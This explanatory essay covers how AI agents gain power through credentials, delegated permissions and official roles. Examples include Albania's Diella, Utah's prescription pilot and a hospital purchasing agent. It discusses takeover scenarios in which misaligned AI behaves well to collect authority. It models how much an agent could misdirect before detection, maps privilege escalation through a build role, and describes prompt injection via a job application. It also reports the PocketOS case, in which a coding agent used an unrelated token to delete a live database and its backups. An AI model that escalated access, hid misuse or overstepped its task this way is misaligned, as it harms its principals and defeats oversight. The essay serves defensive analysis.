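# Credentials, delegated authority and institutional permissions as sources of power for AI systems

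## What counts as authority, and how an AI system comes to hold it

Authority is the power to have a system, an institution or a person treat an action as valid, and it doesn't require owning the resources the action uses. A bank clerk can move a customer's savings and a network administrator can delete a company's files, though neither owns the money or the disks. AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools and accounts as well as through text shown to a user, now hold this kind of authority too. They get it by delegation, in which one party lets another act with some of its authority. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

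Five kinds of authority matter most for AI systems. Administrator access lets its holder change a computer system itself, for example by creating accounts, altering settings or giving permissions to others. Signing rights let the holder digitally sign software or documents, which everyone who trusts the signature then accepts as genuine. Approval rights only let the holder accept or refuse what someone else proposes, but a payment or a change to a program may have to wait for that approval. Payment rights let the holder commit money from an account, usually up to a limit. The fifth kind, the standing to instruct people, is not enforced by any machine and depends on people believing they should comply, as when staff act on a message from the finance director.

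### The steps between a request and its effect

Most authorised actions on a computer pass through four steps. A party proves who it is (authentication), the system checks whether that identity may do what it asks (authorisation), the system carries out the action (execution), and it records what happened (logging). The proof is a credential, such as a password, a token, a certificate or an API key (a string of characters that one program presents to another). The system checks the request against permissions, which are rules that let a given identity perform a given action on a given resource.

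South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, use the example of booking a holiday. An office version would be an employee asking an AI agent to book a flight to a conference through her account. To find the dates, the agent reads her calendar, using a token that the calendar service issued to it after she clicked through a consent screen. The service recognises the token as hers, checks that it covers reading, and returns the entries. The agent then goes to the company's booking site, which authenticates her account, checks that staff of her grade may buy economy tickets up to a set price, and approves the purchase. The airline issues a ticket and her employer owes the money. The log shows that her account bought a ticket at 14:02, but it doesn't show that software chose the flight.

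So a single errand involves several permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's work needs a new authorisation decision at every boundary it crosses, because a valid permission at one boundary does not guarantee permission at the next. In the travel case, permission to read the calendar does not cover passing its contents to a price-comparison site.

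This matters because an AI agent chooses its own steps, whereas programmers fix the steps of conventional software in advance. An agent might book directly with the airline, or it might give the traveller's passport details to an outside service that finds cheaper fares. Both routes end with the same ticket. Zhou and Zhang conclude that finishing the task does not establish that the agent stayed within its authority.

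The last step, logging, is often weaker than it sounds. South and colleagues ask for auditability, meaning that all parties can inspect the claims and credentials behind an action and verify that nobody has altered them. A record in one company's booking system, where that company's administrators may be able to edit it, does not meet this standard.

### Being able to act and having the right to act

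The authorisation step compares a credential with a rule. It does not test whether whoever presents the credential obtained it properly, or whether the principal wanted this particular action. A thief with the employee's password therefore passes every check that she would pass, and is technically able to book flights despite having no right to do so.

An over-broad credential creates the same gap without a theft. Perhaps the employee also manages her team's travel, so her account can cancel colleagues' trips. The agent she asked to book one flight can then cancel twelve other people's bookings, and the booking site would process the cancellations as valid. The reverse can also happen, as when someone who is entitled to book can't log in because their password has expired.

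Zhou and Zhang offer useful terms for describing an agent's rights. A grant delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. The tools available to an agent show only which actions it could initiate, not whether it has the right to take them.

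The gap between what a system has the right to do and what it can do deserves more attention with AI agents than with ordinary software, because people often write an agent's limits only in its instructions. South and colleagues consider a user who pastes credit card details into the prompt and tells the agent to keep to a budget. This restricts what the agent has the right to spend but not what it can spend, so the budget holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody tricks it. They would prefer the booking service to store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit, which would restrict both.

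An agent may also encounter instructions in the text it reads, such as a sentence on a web page telling it to choose business class. Zhou and Zhang argue that such material may inform an agent's decisions but does not gain authority merely by entering its context (the text the model is working from). They are right about entitlement, but whether the upgrade goes through depends on the price limit at the booking site.

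Credentials can also mislead the party that accepts them. South and colleagues give another example, a hypothetical one, in which a physician's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and opens the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes. It adds a standard caveat about incomplete information, which the physician overlooks. The agent's access broke no rules, but the login carried no information about what the agent couldn't do, so nothing prompted the portal to send the video to a human.

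Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, an organisation can be bound by an action its agent had no right to take if the organisation's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent was authorised.

### Whose account the agent uses

Organisations usually give an AI agent access in one of three ways. One is to let the agent act under a user's own account, as in the travel example. This takes almost no setup, but the agent inherits all of the user's permissions, and the log records its actions as hers.

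An AI system may also act under a service account that belongs to no person and that several programs or teams share. Such an account tends to have every permission that any of them needs. If something goes wrong, the log shows which account was used but not which program or team was responsible.

The third option is to give the agent its own identity. An administrator can then grant it only the permissions for booking travel, see its actions separately from the employee's, and switch it off without locking the employee out. This option takes more work, but it follows the principle of least privilege, under which an identity should hold only the permissions its task needs.

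The main figures on how common these arrangements are come from an online survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, ran in January 2026 among 228 IT and security professionals. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports that 52% of organisations had agents acting under an application or workload identity, 43% under a shared or generic service account, 36% under the agent's own dedicated identity, and 31% under a human user's identity, while 12% were unsure. An application or workload identity belongs to a running piece of software, of which the agent may be only one part, so it falls between a shared account and a dedicated identity. The answers add up to 174% because many organisations use more than one arrangement.

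Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The survey counted organisations, not agents, so a firm with one agent on a shared account and five hundred with their own identities would appear under both answers. The data therefore cannot really support Baron's heading that most AI agents borrow an identity. The executive summary gives the other three percentages but leaves out the 36%. It also states that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish AI activity from human activity, but the underlying result is that 68% did not say they could do so "very clearly". The data do seem to support the looser finding that no single arrangement dominates and that many firms mix them.

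Only 18% of respondents to the same survey said that an agent's access is typically determined by the agent's own permissions. Another 23% named the permissions of the human making the request, 25% named predefined rules or automation logic, 11% named a shared account, and 4% said that nobody had explicitly scoped the access. An agent can evidently have its own identity in a system while its access still depends on someone else's permissions.

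The time needed to set up authentication probably explains part of this, since borrowing an existing account takes minutes. Among all respondents, 23% said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes one to three days of work, 20% said four to ten days, and about a third did not know.

South and colleagues propose a delegation credential that identifies both the user and the AI agent, so the agent doesn't have to act under only one of the two identities. The user would issue the credential, which would list what the agent may do and carry a cryptographic signature that others can check. A booking site could then verify that it was dealing with an AI agent acting for a specific person, and that this person had granted the permission in question. The scheme builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people connect apps to their accounts,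 which makes adoption more plausible than for a new system.

### Authority from an office or a licence

Governments confer authority without passwords when they appoint people to offices or license them to practise professions. Others then treat those people's decisions as valid. Albania and Utah have each gone part of the way towards doing this for an AI system.

Albania's Diella is the more famous case. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal for documents and services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a government minister that would take all decisions on public tenders, according to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025). The presidential decree of 15 September 2025 was much more modest, giving Rama himself responsibility for setting up and running the "virtual minister", according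 to Top Channel's *Ministrja Diella mbetet pjesë e qeverisë, Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën e opozitës* (2026).

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges refused. The court announced that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers (Epoka e Re, *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella*, 2026). In the full reasons, released on 9 November, the judges described Diella as a program without legal capacity, an instrument for processing data in procurement, and not a minister in the legal sense (Zëri, *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026). The rules on who may become a minister therefore did not apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the passages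 out as unconstitutional.

The opposition lost largely because the court agreed that Diella holds no office. The court found no ground for reviewing the decree. The decree's wording affected only the prime minister and set no general rule, the deputies were not a party to any conflict between branches of government, and there was no actual official whose appointment the court could examine.

Rama's own account has moved in the same direction. In Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*, he said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" It is also unclear how much procurement work the system does. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has described bringing AI into public procurement as an aim for the autumn of the following year, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a page from the government's Media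 and Information Agency. In November 2026, Rama announced that a second assistant, "Gjoni", would join Diella in a new procurement system, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

Formally, then, the prime minister can overrule Diella whenever he likes, though he says it makes no decisions. It is harder to say who could steer it. *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that the state agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. If officials came to sign whatever the system recommended, they would keep formal authority (the recognised right to decide), but whoever configures the system would gain real authority (effective control over what is decided).

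In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system holds no title, but its decisions take effect. A prescription is a pure form of authority, since a pharmacist hands over the drug because someone with the legal power to prescribe has authorised it. The pilot relies on a Utah law that lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relax particular rules for a company for a limited time. At launch it covered about 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The system could renew an existing prescription but not start a new one.

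People can overrule the system at several stages. A pharmacist can decline to fill a prescription that looks wrong, and the state can end the arrangement. Under the launch terms, physicians also review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system refers uncertain cases to a physician, but no physician has to look at a routine renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

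## Authority over other people's resources compared with ownership

Utah's prescription system owns no medicines, but pharmacists dispense them based on its decisions. Buying the same pills would not give someone the right to dispense them. Discussions of how an AI system might become powerful still tend to start with things it could acquire. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists money, computing power, automated factories and human labour among the things a system might try to control against its designers' wishes.

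Authority over other people's resources can give an AI system the same use of them as ownership would. It is arguably a stronger source of power than ownership, but also arguably a much weaker one, because the owner can revoke it.

### What authority adds

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent the right to place orders against its $40 million annual supplies budget. The agent needs only an entry in the purchasing system to direct that money, whereas to own the same amount it would have to earn it, steal it or persuade someone to give it away.

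Some resources can't be bought, but a company can still influence how they are used. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In the past, an individual could influence bail decisions across several US jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could influence thousands of cases by choosing one definition of fairness over another, because courts consulted the program's scores.

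Lazar measures power over people by its degree (how strongly the holder can affect someone), its scope (how much of that person's life the holder can affect) and its concentration (how many people one holder can affect). He calls automated systems force multipliers because they can increase all three. A purchasing agent for one hospital has a narrow scope. If a company's agent does the purchasing for five hundred hospitals, its scope in each is just as narrow, but the company's power is far more concentrated.

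Authority is also easier to acquire than ownership, because whoever grants it usually wants something done. The seller of an asset tries to push the price up, but a hospital that wants its shelves stocked will set up the agent's purchasing account itself.

Authority also lets an AI system direct other people's work. Carlsmith suggests that a power-seeking system might get people to work for it through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion. Each of these takes resources or effort, or risks exposure. The most ordinary reason people do things at work is that the request came through the usual channel. Carlsmith's list omits this, though he recognises elsewhere that a system can have influence through people following its instructions. When the hospital's agent places an order, a warehouse worker picks the goods, a driver delivers them and a clerk pays the invoice, while their employers pay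 the wages of all three.

Such an order attracts little attention, whereas an AI system that acquires its own property is conspicuous. As an example of a problem that is easy to correct, Carlsmith describes a lab that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. Few AI systems have any reason to open a wallet, so the attempt alone is a warning sign. But a purchasing agent is supposed to buy supplies, so a reviewer has to examine the content of its orders to find a bad one among thousands of good ones.

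### Obedience and resistance

Weber's distinction between power and *Herrschaft* in *Economy and Society* (1922) helps to explain what kind of power this is. He defined power (*Macht*) as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. *Herrschaft*, translated into English as "imperative control", is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a specific content. It is narrower than power because it does not cover every way of exercising power or influence over others, as Weber notes in the chapter *The Types of Authority and Imperative Co-ordination*.

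Both definitions concern what is likely to happen, and neither requires a title. If the hospital's staff telephone a manager to confirm every order the agent places, the agent has the right to place orders but little imperative control. If the same staff do whatever a chatbot suggests, the chatbot has a good deal of imperative control even though it has no formal role.

Weber also tied obedience to a particular command and a particular group. A supplier will ship surgical gloves on the agent's order, but the finance office probably won't wire money to a stranger at the same agent's request. The agent can therefore do less with the $40 million budget than the figure suggests.

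Authority and ownership differ most when somebody resists. Most of the people who carry out the agent's orders do so because nobody has objected. Once the hospital's managers object, the staff and suppliers stop, and the agent can't make them continue. In Weber's terms, the agent had a lot of imperative control, because people obeyed its orders, but very little power, because it couldn't get its way against resistance.

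Ownership also depends on other people, but it is harder to take away than delegated authority. Money in a bank account is useful only while the bank follows the account holder's instructions, and a court can freeze the account. But the bank needs a reason to refuse its customer, while a hospital can withdraw a purchasing account from a piece of software without one.

### The case for owning things

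The hospital's agent can buy only from approved suppliers, up to a spending limit, and for purposes the catalogue covers. The purchasing system logs each order, and the agent keeps its access only while the hospital trusts it. An owner faces few of these restrictions. Someone with $200,000 of her own can keep it for ten years and then spend it on almost anything without telling anyone why.

Owned resources are also harder to take away on suspicion alone. An employee whose manager suspects her of fraud may lose her building pass and passwords that same afternoon, but she keeps her house and savings unless someone wins a court case against her.

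This last advantage is smaller for an AI system. An AI system generally cannot hold legal title to property, so anything it "owned" would be an account or wallet that it controlled. If the system still runs on its developer's servers, the developer can end both its ownership and its authority by shutting it down. In Carlsmith's wallet example, the lab does this, and the wallet is then of no use to the system. Carlsmith contrasts this with a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, which people might find very hard to eradicate. Property would be worth much more to that system.

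### A simple model

Suppose an agent uses its authority for actions that its principal would stop if the principal noticed them. Each action directs an amount *a* of resources and has a probability *q* of being detected. Detection ends the agent's authority before that action completes.

The first action completes with probability 1 − *q*. The second completes only if both escape detection, which has probability (1 − *q*)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of completed actions:

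(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)³ + … = (1 − *q*)/*q*

The expected total is therefore *a*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If each action directs $50,000 and has a 2% risk of detection, the agent completes 49 actions on average and directs $2.45 million. If the risk is 20%, it completes four on average and directs $200,000, about a twelfth as much.

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. At 2%, the agent has about an even chance of completing 34 actions or fewer, worth at most $1.7 million. At 20%, it has a one in five chance of completing none.

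The formula also gives a break-even point against an owned budget *B*. An AI system can direct more money through authority than through ownership when *q* is below *a*/(*a* + *B*). With actions of $50,000, the risk of detection per action must be under about 4.8% for the system to direct more than an owned budget of $1 million, and under about 0.5% for $10 million.

The basic formula doesn't account for the possibility that the resources within reach may run out, that the owner may recover some of what the agent spent, or that the risk of detection may rise as the agent does more. The table adds these factors one at a time, again with actions of $50,000.

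| Assumption | Expected total, 2% risk | Expected total, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | $2,450,000 | $200,000 |
| Only $1 million within reach | $814,000 | $198,000 |
| Owner recovers 80% of the money | $490,000 | $40,000 |
| Risk rises by one percentage point after each action | $516,000 | $168,000 |

A ceiling barely changes the total for an agent that its principal will soon catch, but it cuts the total by two thirds for an agent that is hard to catch. Rising risk has a similar effect. So the very large totals that make authority look attractive depend most on the simplifications.

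The risk of detection may also rise with the size of each action. Suppose it rises in strict proportion, so that an action of $50,000 carries a 2% risk and one of $500,000 carries a 20% risk. The larger actions then yield an expected total of $2 million, which is less than the smaller ones yield. Cutting each action to $5,000 raises the total only to about $2.5 million, and smaller actions cannot raise it further. Under this assumption, the limit depends on how closely the principal monitors each dollar, and the agent gains little by changing the size of its actions.

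Comparing authority to direct $50,000 with owning $50,000 also overstates the power that authority gives. The hospital's agent may direct $2.45 million and still obtain only gloves, which go to the hospital's own storeroom, whereas an owner can spend money on whatever she needs.

Authority over other people's resources is more useful than an owned budget when the pool of resources is large, each use looks routine and the permitted uses serve the holder's purpose. It is less useful when someone checks each action properly, the limits are low or the owner can reverse the results.

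The length of the task also matters. A plan that needs ten years of steady funding suits ownership better, because one moment of suspicion would end delegated authority. A single irreversible act, such as publishing confidential patient records, needs the authority only once. Even with a 20% risk of detection, the first action succeeds four times in five. Withdrawing the authority afterwards doesn't make the records confidential again, and some credentials keep working for a while after they are withdrawn.

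### Gaining influence by being useful

Several writers on AI risk think a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what people want from it, could gain influence through the jobs people give it. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that influence-seeking systems would at first rely on "making themselves useful and looking as innocuous as possible". They might earn money for their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that more people would consult them.

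Carlsmith describes deployment as the point at which a system moves from development and testing to having real-world influence. Deployment is often a series of decisions, each of which gives an agent somewhat more influence. Carlsmith's analogy is a species of chimpanzee that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than humans. The chimps will design vaccines and political strategies in return for food and entertainment. They start out in a laboratory, but people who had a pandemic to stop or a senate race to win would find it increasingly hard not to use the chimps in ways that gave them influence outside the laboratory.

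*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) sketches two ways in which artificial general intelligence, or AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of tasks, might take power. In the first, people use AI systems as personal assistants. The assistants manipulate their users emotionally, give them biased information and receive responsibility for more and more important decisions, until they effectively control large corporations. In the second, AI systems design and build weapons more powerful than those under human control, which is closer to the ownership route. Ngo and colleagues report that many other alignment researchers worry more about the gradual loss of control in the first sketch.

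They offer thin evidence for the assistant scenario. Their early example is that many users feel romantically attached to chatbots such as Replika. This is relevant to whether AI can win people's trust, but hardly to how a board of directors would hand over a company.

These arguments also require a reason for a system with bad goals to behave well long enough to collect authority. Ngo and colleagues point out that high scores in training make supervisors more likely to trust a system and deploy copies of it, so a system that wanted long-term influence would have reason to score well. Christiano adds that if people give more influence to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to get it. He doesn't claim to know how often training would produce such systems.

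The delegation doesn't depend on the agent's motive, however. A hospital would give the same account to an honest purchasing agent and a scheming one, since both would behave identically up to that point. The motive only changes how the agent uses the account later.

### Whether the owner can still take it back

Carlsmith does not think it certain that AI systems seeking power on a large scale would succeed. Governments, companies and financial institutions are likely to have many kinds of monitoring in place, and serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. This is the case against authority as a source of power, applied to AI, and it depends on people being both able and willing to withdraw the authority they have granted.

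Willingness to withdraw authority may be weaker than the ability to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe an organisation that keeps the legal right and the physical means to switch off a system but has no workable alternative to it, so switching it off would cause serious disruption. They don't think this outcome is inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work and rehearsed procedures for switching over all make withdrawal less disruptive.

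In the simple model, dependence has the same effect as a lower risk of detection. If a hospital notices misuse at the 2% rate but takes no action in half of those cases because it can't manage without the agent, the effective risk is 1%. The expected total then roughly doubles, to $4.95 million, even though the hospital's monitoring hasn't changed.

Christiano imagines a more extreme version. As armies, police forces and bureaucracies automate, leaders might one day find that they hold nominal authority over institutions they no longer control. Military leaders might give an order, see it ignored, and have the same problem when they try to respond through other automated institutions.

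An owner who acts only through other people or AI agents depends on their obedience as much as an official does. Christiano also describes investors who still own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, while advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. The advantage Weber's distinction seemed to give owners therefore holds mainly for those who can use their property without much help.

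### Who holds the power

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an assessment of an AI system's power should cover what the system can actually cause as well as what it is permitted to do. They point out that a system may have broader access than its rights allow, which is a familiar problem, and that it may also influence the person who holds the right to decide.

The hospital's agent could have more power than its job description shows. The description might mention only its permission to order supplies worth up to $50,000, while its login also lets it edit suppliers' bank details and a manager signs whatever it recommends above the limit.

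Sienicki and Sienicki also propose a formula in which a system's effective power depends on its capabilities, autonomy, access to resources, delegated authority and coordination with other systems, and on the controls around it. They deliberately leave open how these factors combine, so the formula is useful as a checklist but can't be used to calculate how much authority would make up for a lack of owned resources.

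Roughly, Lazar thinks a system very likely has power of its own over someone if it can substantially affect that person, could have done otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. It does not have to be conscious or morally responsible. If the hospital's agent only applies preset purchasing rules, it is a tool, and the hospital has the power over its suppliers. That may change if the agent's behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale beyond its operators' effective control.

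Lazar considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that already exercise power over their users. That seems hasty by his own test, because the companies that provide these models can restrict and retrain them. He also describes image and text models' refusals of certain requests as a means of governing users, but that looks more like the provider's power than the model's. His test gives a clearer answer for an agent that completes thousands of transactions before anyone looks at them.

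In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, the independent researcher Shariff (2026) argues that people, rather than AI agents, hold the power. In Shariff's account, people persistently organise themselves in ways that open a gap between formal authority and actual obedience, whereas an AI agent pursues whatever objective it is given and has no interest of its own in gathering authority. Shariff does not find this reassuring, because an agent without ambition is a "perfect instrument" for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it consults to find out what it may do. Using Weber's distinction, Shariff argues that when a company adopts AI agents, the gap between the right to command and the likelihood of obedience does not close but moves to the people who configure them, as it might have done with Albania's Diella.

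Shariff recommends that an independent body, such as a board risk committee or an outside auditor, oversee whoever controls an agent's design. The paper also proposes a score for how far an organisation's documented authority differs from its practice, though nobody has yet tested the method.

The claim that agents have no interest in authority is the weakest part of the argument, because Shariff gives no evidence for it. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments that suggest otherwise. In text-based games, language models fine-tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. In another study, larger models with more training on human feedback expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals. These results concern games and stated preferences, so they don't show that a purchasing agent would try to enlarge its budget. Sienicki and Sienicki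 argue more carefully that access and freedom of action could help a system reach some other goal, depending on the system and its constraints.

Shariff's practical recommendation doesn't depend on settling this. A manager who misuses an agent and an agent that misuses its position would both act through the same permissions, so in either case the hospital has reason to check who sets them.

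## Administrator access and how one permission leads to others

Administrator access differs in kind from ordinary access because it lets the holder change who has access. A purchasing clerk can place orders up to her $50,000 limit. An administrator of the same system may have no right to place orders, but she can raise the clerk's limit, create an account for a second clerk or give herself the right to buy.

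An administrator is hard to restrict from inside the system because she can often lift any limit it places on her. If she expects to lose her account, she can create another one first, and whoever disables the original may not know that the second exists. She may also be able to edit the logs that would reveal the second account. Safeguards work better when they are kept in a system she doesn't administer, such as a copy of the logs held at another company or a backup behind a separate login.

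An account can have nearly the same power as an administrator account without being labelled as one. Someone who can read an administrator's email may be able to take over the administrator's account, because many services send password resets by email. An account's holder may therefore be able to do far more than the permissions listed on the account.

### Permissions as a graph

A graph of points joined by arrows gives a fuller picture of an identity's authority. Each account, program, credential and resource is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if whoever controls A can obtain or control B. An identity's effective authority is everything it can reach by following the arrows, in any number of steps.

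Let *R*(*x*) be the set of points reachable from identity *x*, including *x* itself, and let *W*(*y*) be the permissions assigned to point *y*. The effective authority of *x* is the union of *W*(*y*) over every *y* in *R*(*x*). A holder of a permission to grant permissions can create new arrows, so the calculation must add every such arrow, recompute *R*(*x*), and repeat until nothing new appears.

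In relation-based access control, which *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) builds on, permissions follow from chains of relations. An employee might be able to open a document because she belongs to a team that owns the folder containing it. When she requests the document, the system looks for a path that connects her to it. Google's Zanzibar is a well-known implementation.

A graph of that kind contains only the relations that someone has entered as policy. A graph of effective authority must also include relations that arise in other ways, such as the link from a shared document to a password someone pasted into it.

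### A worked example

Suppose a software company gives an AI agent permission to read its source code and to edit its build script, the file of steps that turns the code into a finished program. The build system runs that script using a cloud role, a named set of permissions at the company's cloud provider. This role can read build files, upload finished programs and grant any of the company's other roles.

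| What the agent reaches | How it gets there | Permissions added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own account | The company granted it | Read code, edit the build script | 2 |
| Build role | The build system runs the edited script with this role | Read build files, upload programs, grant roles | 5 |
| Database role | The build role can grant it | Read, change and delete records | 8 |
| Backup role | The build role can grant it | Read and delete backups | 10 |
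| Logging role | The build role can grant it | Read logs, switch logging off | 12 |

The agent's account lists two permissions, but through them the agent can reach twelve. A reviewer who opened the account would see nothing alarming, since programmers routinely edit build scripts. If the build system also held the company's signing key, the agent could have programs signed in the company's name.

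The table also helps show which permission to remove. Barring the agent from the build script leaves the agent with one permission, and taking "grant roles" away from the build role leaves it with four. Taking "delete backups" out of the backup role leaves it with eleven. The count is crude because reading a log counts as much as deleting a database.

Reachable permissions are an upper limit on what an agent could do, and some arrows work only part of the time. Ibrahim and Li attach conditions to their arrows. For instance, an employee might let an email agent read her mailbox only while the agent runs inside the company network. If the company in the example let the build role grant roles only during a one-hour maintenance window on Sundays, the agent could reach twelve permissions in that hour and four for the rest of the week. A Tuesday audit of current access alone would find only the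 four. The graph also changes through privilege creep, as people add permissions and forget to remove them.

AI agents create more paths from one permission to another when they hand work to each other. Ibrahim and Li describe a coding agent that passes part of a developer's task to a ticketing agent. They want each grant of permission along such a chain to be narrower than the one before, a property they call attenuation. For example, a manager who can edit both proposals and budgets might let her assistant edit only proposals, and the assistant could then pass on no more than that.

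Attenuation limits the permissions the first agent gives the second. But the second agent may also have permissions from elsewhere, and the first can try to use those by asking it to act.

### The confused deputy

Programmers ran into this problem decades before AI agents existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' code into a form the machine could run, kept statistics on which language features people used. To let it save these statistics, the staff gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the billing records.

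Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user, who did not have permission to write to the billing file, entered its name. The compiler did have permission, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used the user's authority to write debugging output and its own licence to write statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until somebody added the licence.

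Each obvious fix had a problem. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output in its own directory, but some users might have had good reason to put it there. It could have checked for the billing file's name and refused to write to it, but then someone would have had to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

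Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a capability for the billing file couldn't pass one to the compiler. Hardy worked for the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities, so he had a stake in the idea, though his diagnosis of the problem doesn't depend on it.

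An AI agent that reads text from strangers is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose a recruitment agent reads job applications and can also open personnel files. One applicant adds an instruction to attach the salary list to the reply. The applicant can't open that list, but the agent can, so if it follows the instruction, the file system receives a valid request.

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system processes. Ibrahim and Li think such attacks have the same underlying cause as harmful mistakes that involve no attacker, which is that the agent has more privilege when it acts than its task requires. They also argue that warnings in the prompt can't reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools.

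The recruitment agent is harder to protect than the compiler was. The compiler treated the user's text only as a file name, whereas a language model receives its instructions and the job application as one body of text and may act on a sentence from either. Capabilities still help, because if the agent can open only the application and write only to the hiring manager, the applicant can't get the salary list, whatever text the application contains. They help less when a job needs a risky combination of permissions. An assistant that answers staff questions about pay by email needs both the pay data and the ability to send messages, and a permission check won't establish whether a given message answers a genuine question.

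In the graph, everyone whose text an agent reads gets an arrow to that agent. This influence is unreliable because the agent may ignore the text. But if the agent in the build example reads public bug reports, a stranger with no permissions at the company could in principle reach all twelve.

### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 without anyone tricking it. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Most of what is public about the deletion comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, the company's founder. Crane is not a neutral source, because he was angry with two of his suppliers and had already contacted lawyers. Railway, his hosting provider, is not neutral either, but its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database.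 Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central events.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. According to Crane, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) and searched for a token that would let it do so. It found one in a file unrelated to the task.

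Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. It also worked for every other operation on Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway requests, including deleting the volume with the live customer database. Railway's system carried out the deletion in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

The agent got its authority over the database indirectly. It could read the project's files, one file contained the token, the token gave access to the Railway account, and the account controlled the live volume. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) quotes Ram Varadarajan, the head of a security company, asking why anyone gave an AI agent production credentials without a circuit breaker. By Crane's account, nobody did so knowingly, and he writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could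 do.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane presents this reply as a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action without having any record of why it took it. One of the rules it quoted forbade destructive "git commands", but git is a tool for tracking changes to code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API. A better-worded rule might have helped, but it would still have been only an instruction in a prompt, and the token would still have allowed the deletion.

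The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April, although sources disagree. Hackread gives that date, and Crane puts the deletion on a Friday afternoon and describes 23 April as the day before it. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a news report that gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

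Another error is the 30-hour outage mentioned in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry whose text is labeled as AI-generated. Crane wrote in his post that after 30 hours he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data.

### Backups and recovery

The deletion also removed the backups that PocketOS could see. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In the graph, the arrow to the database therefore continues to its backups. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old.

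On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them.

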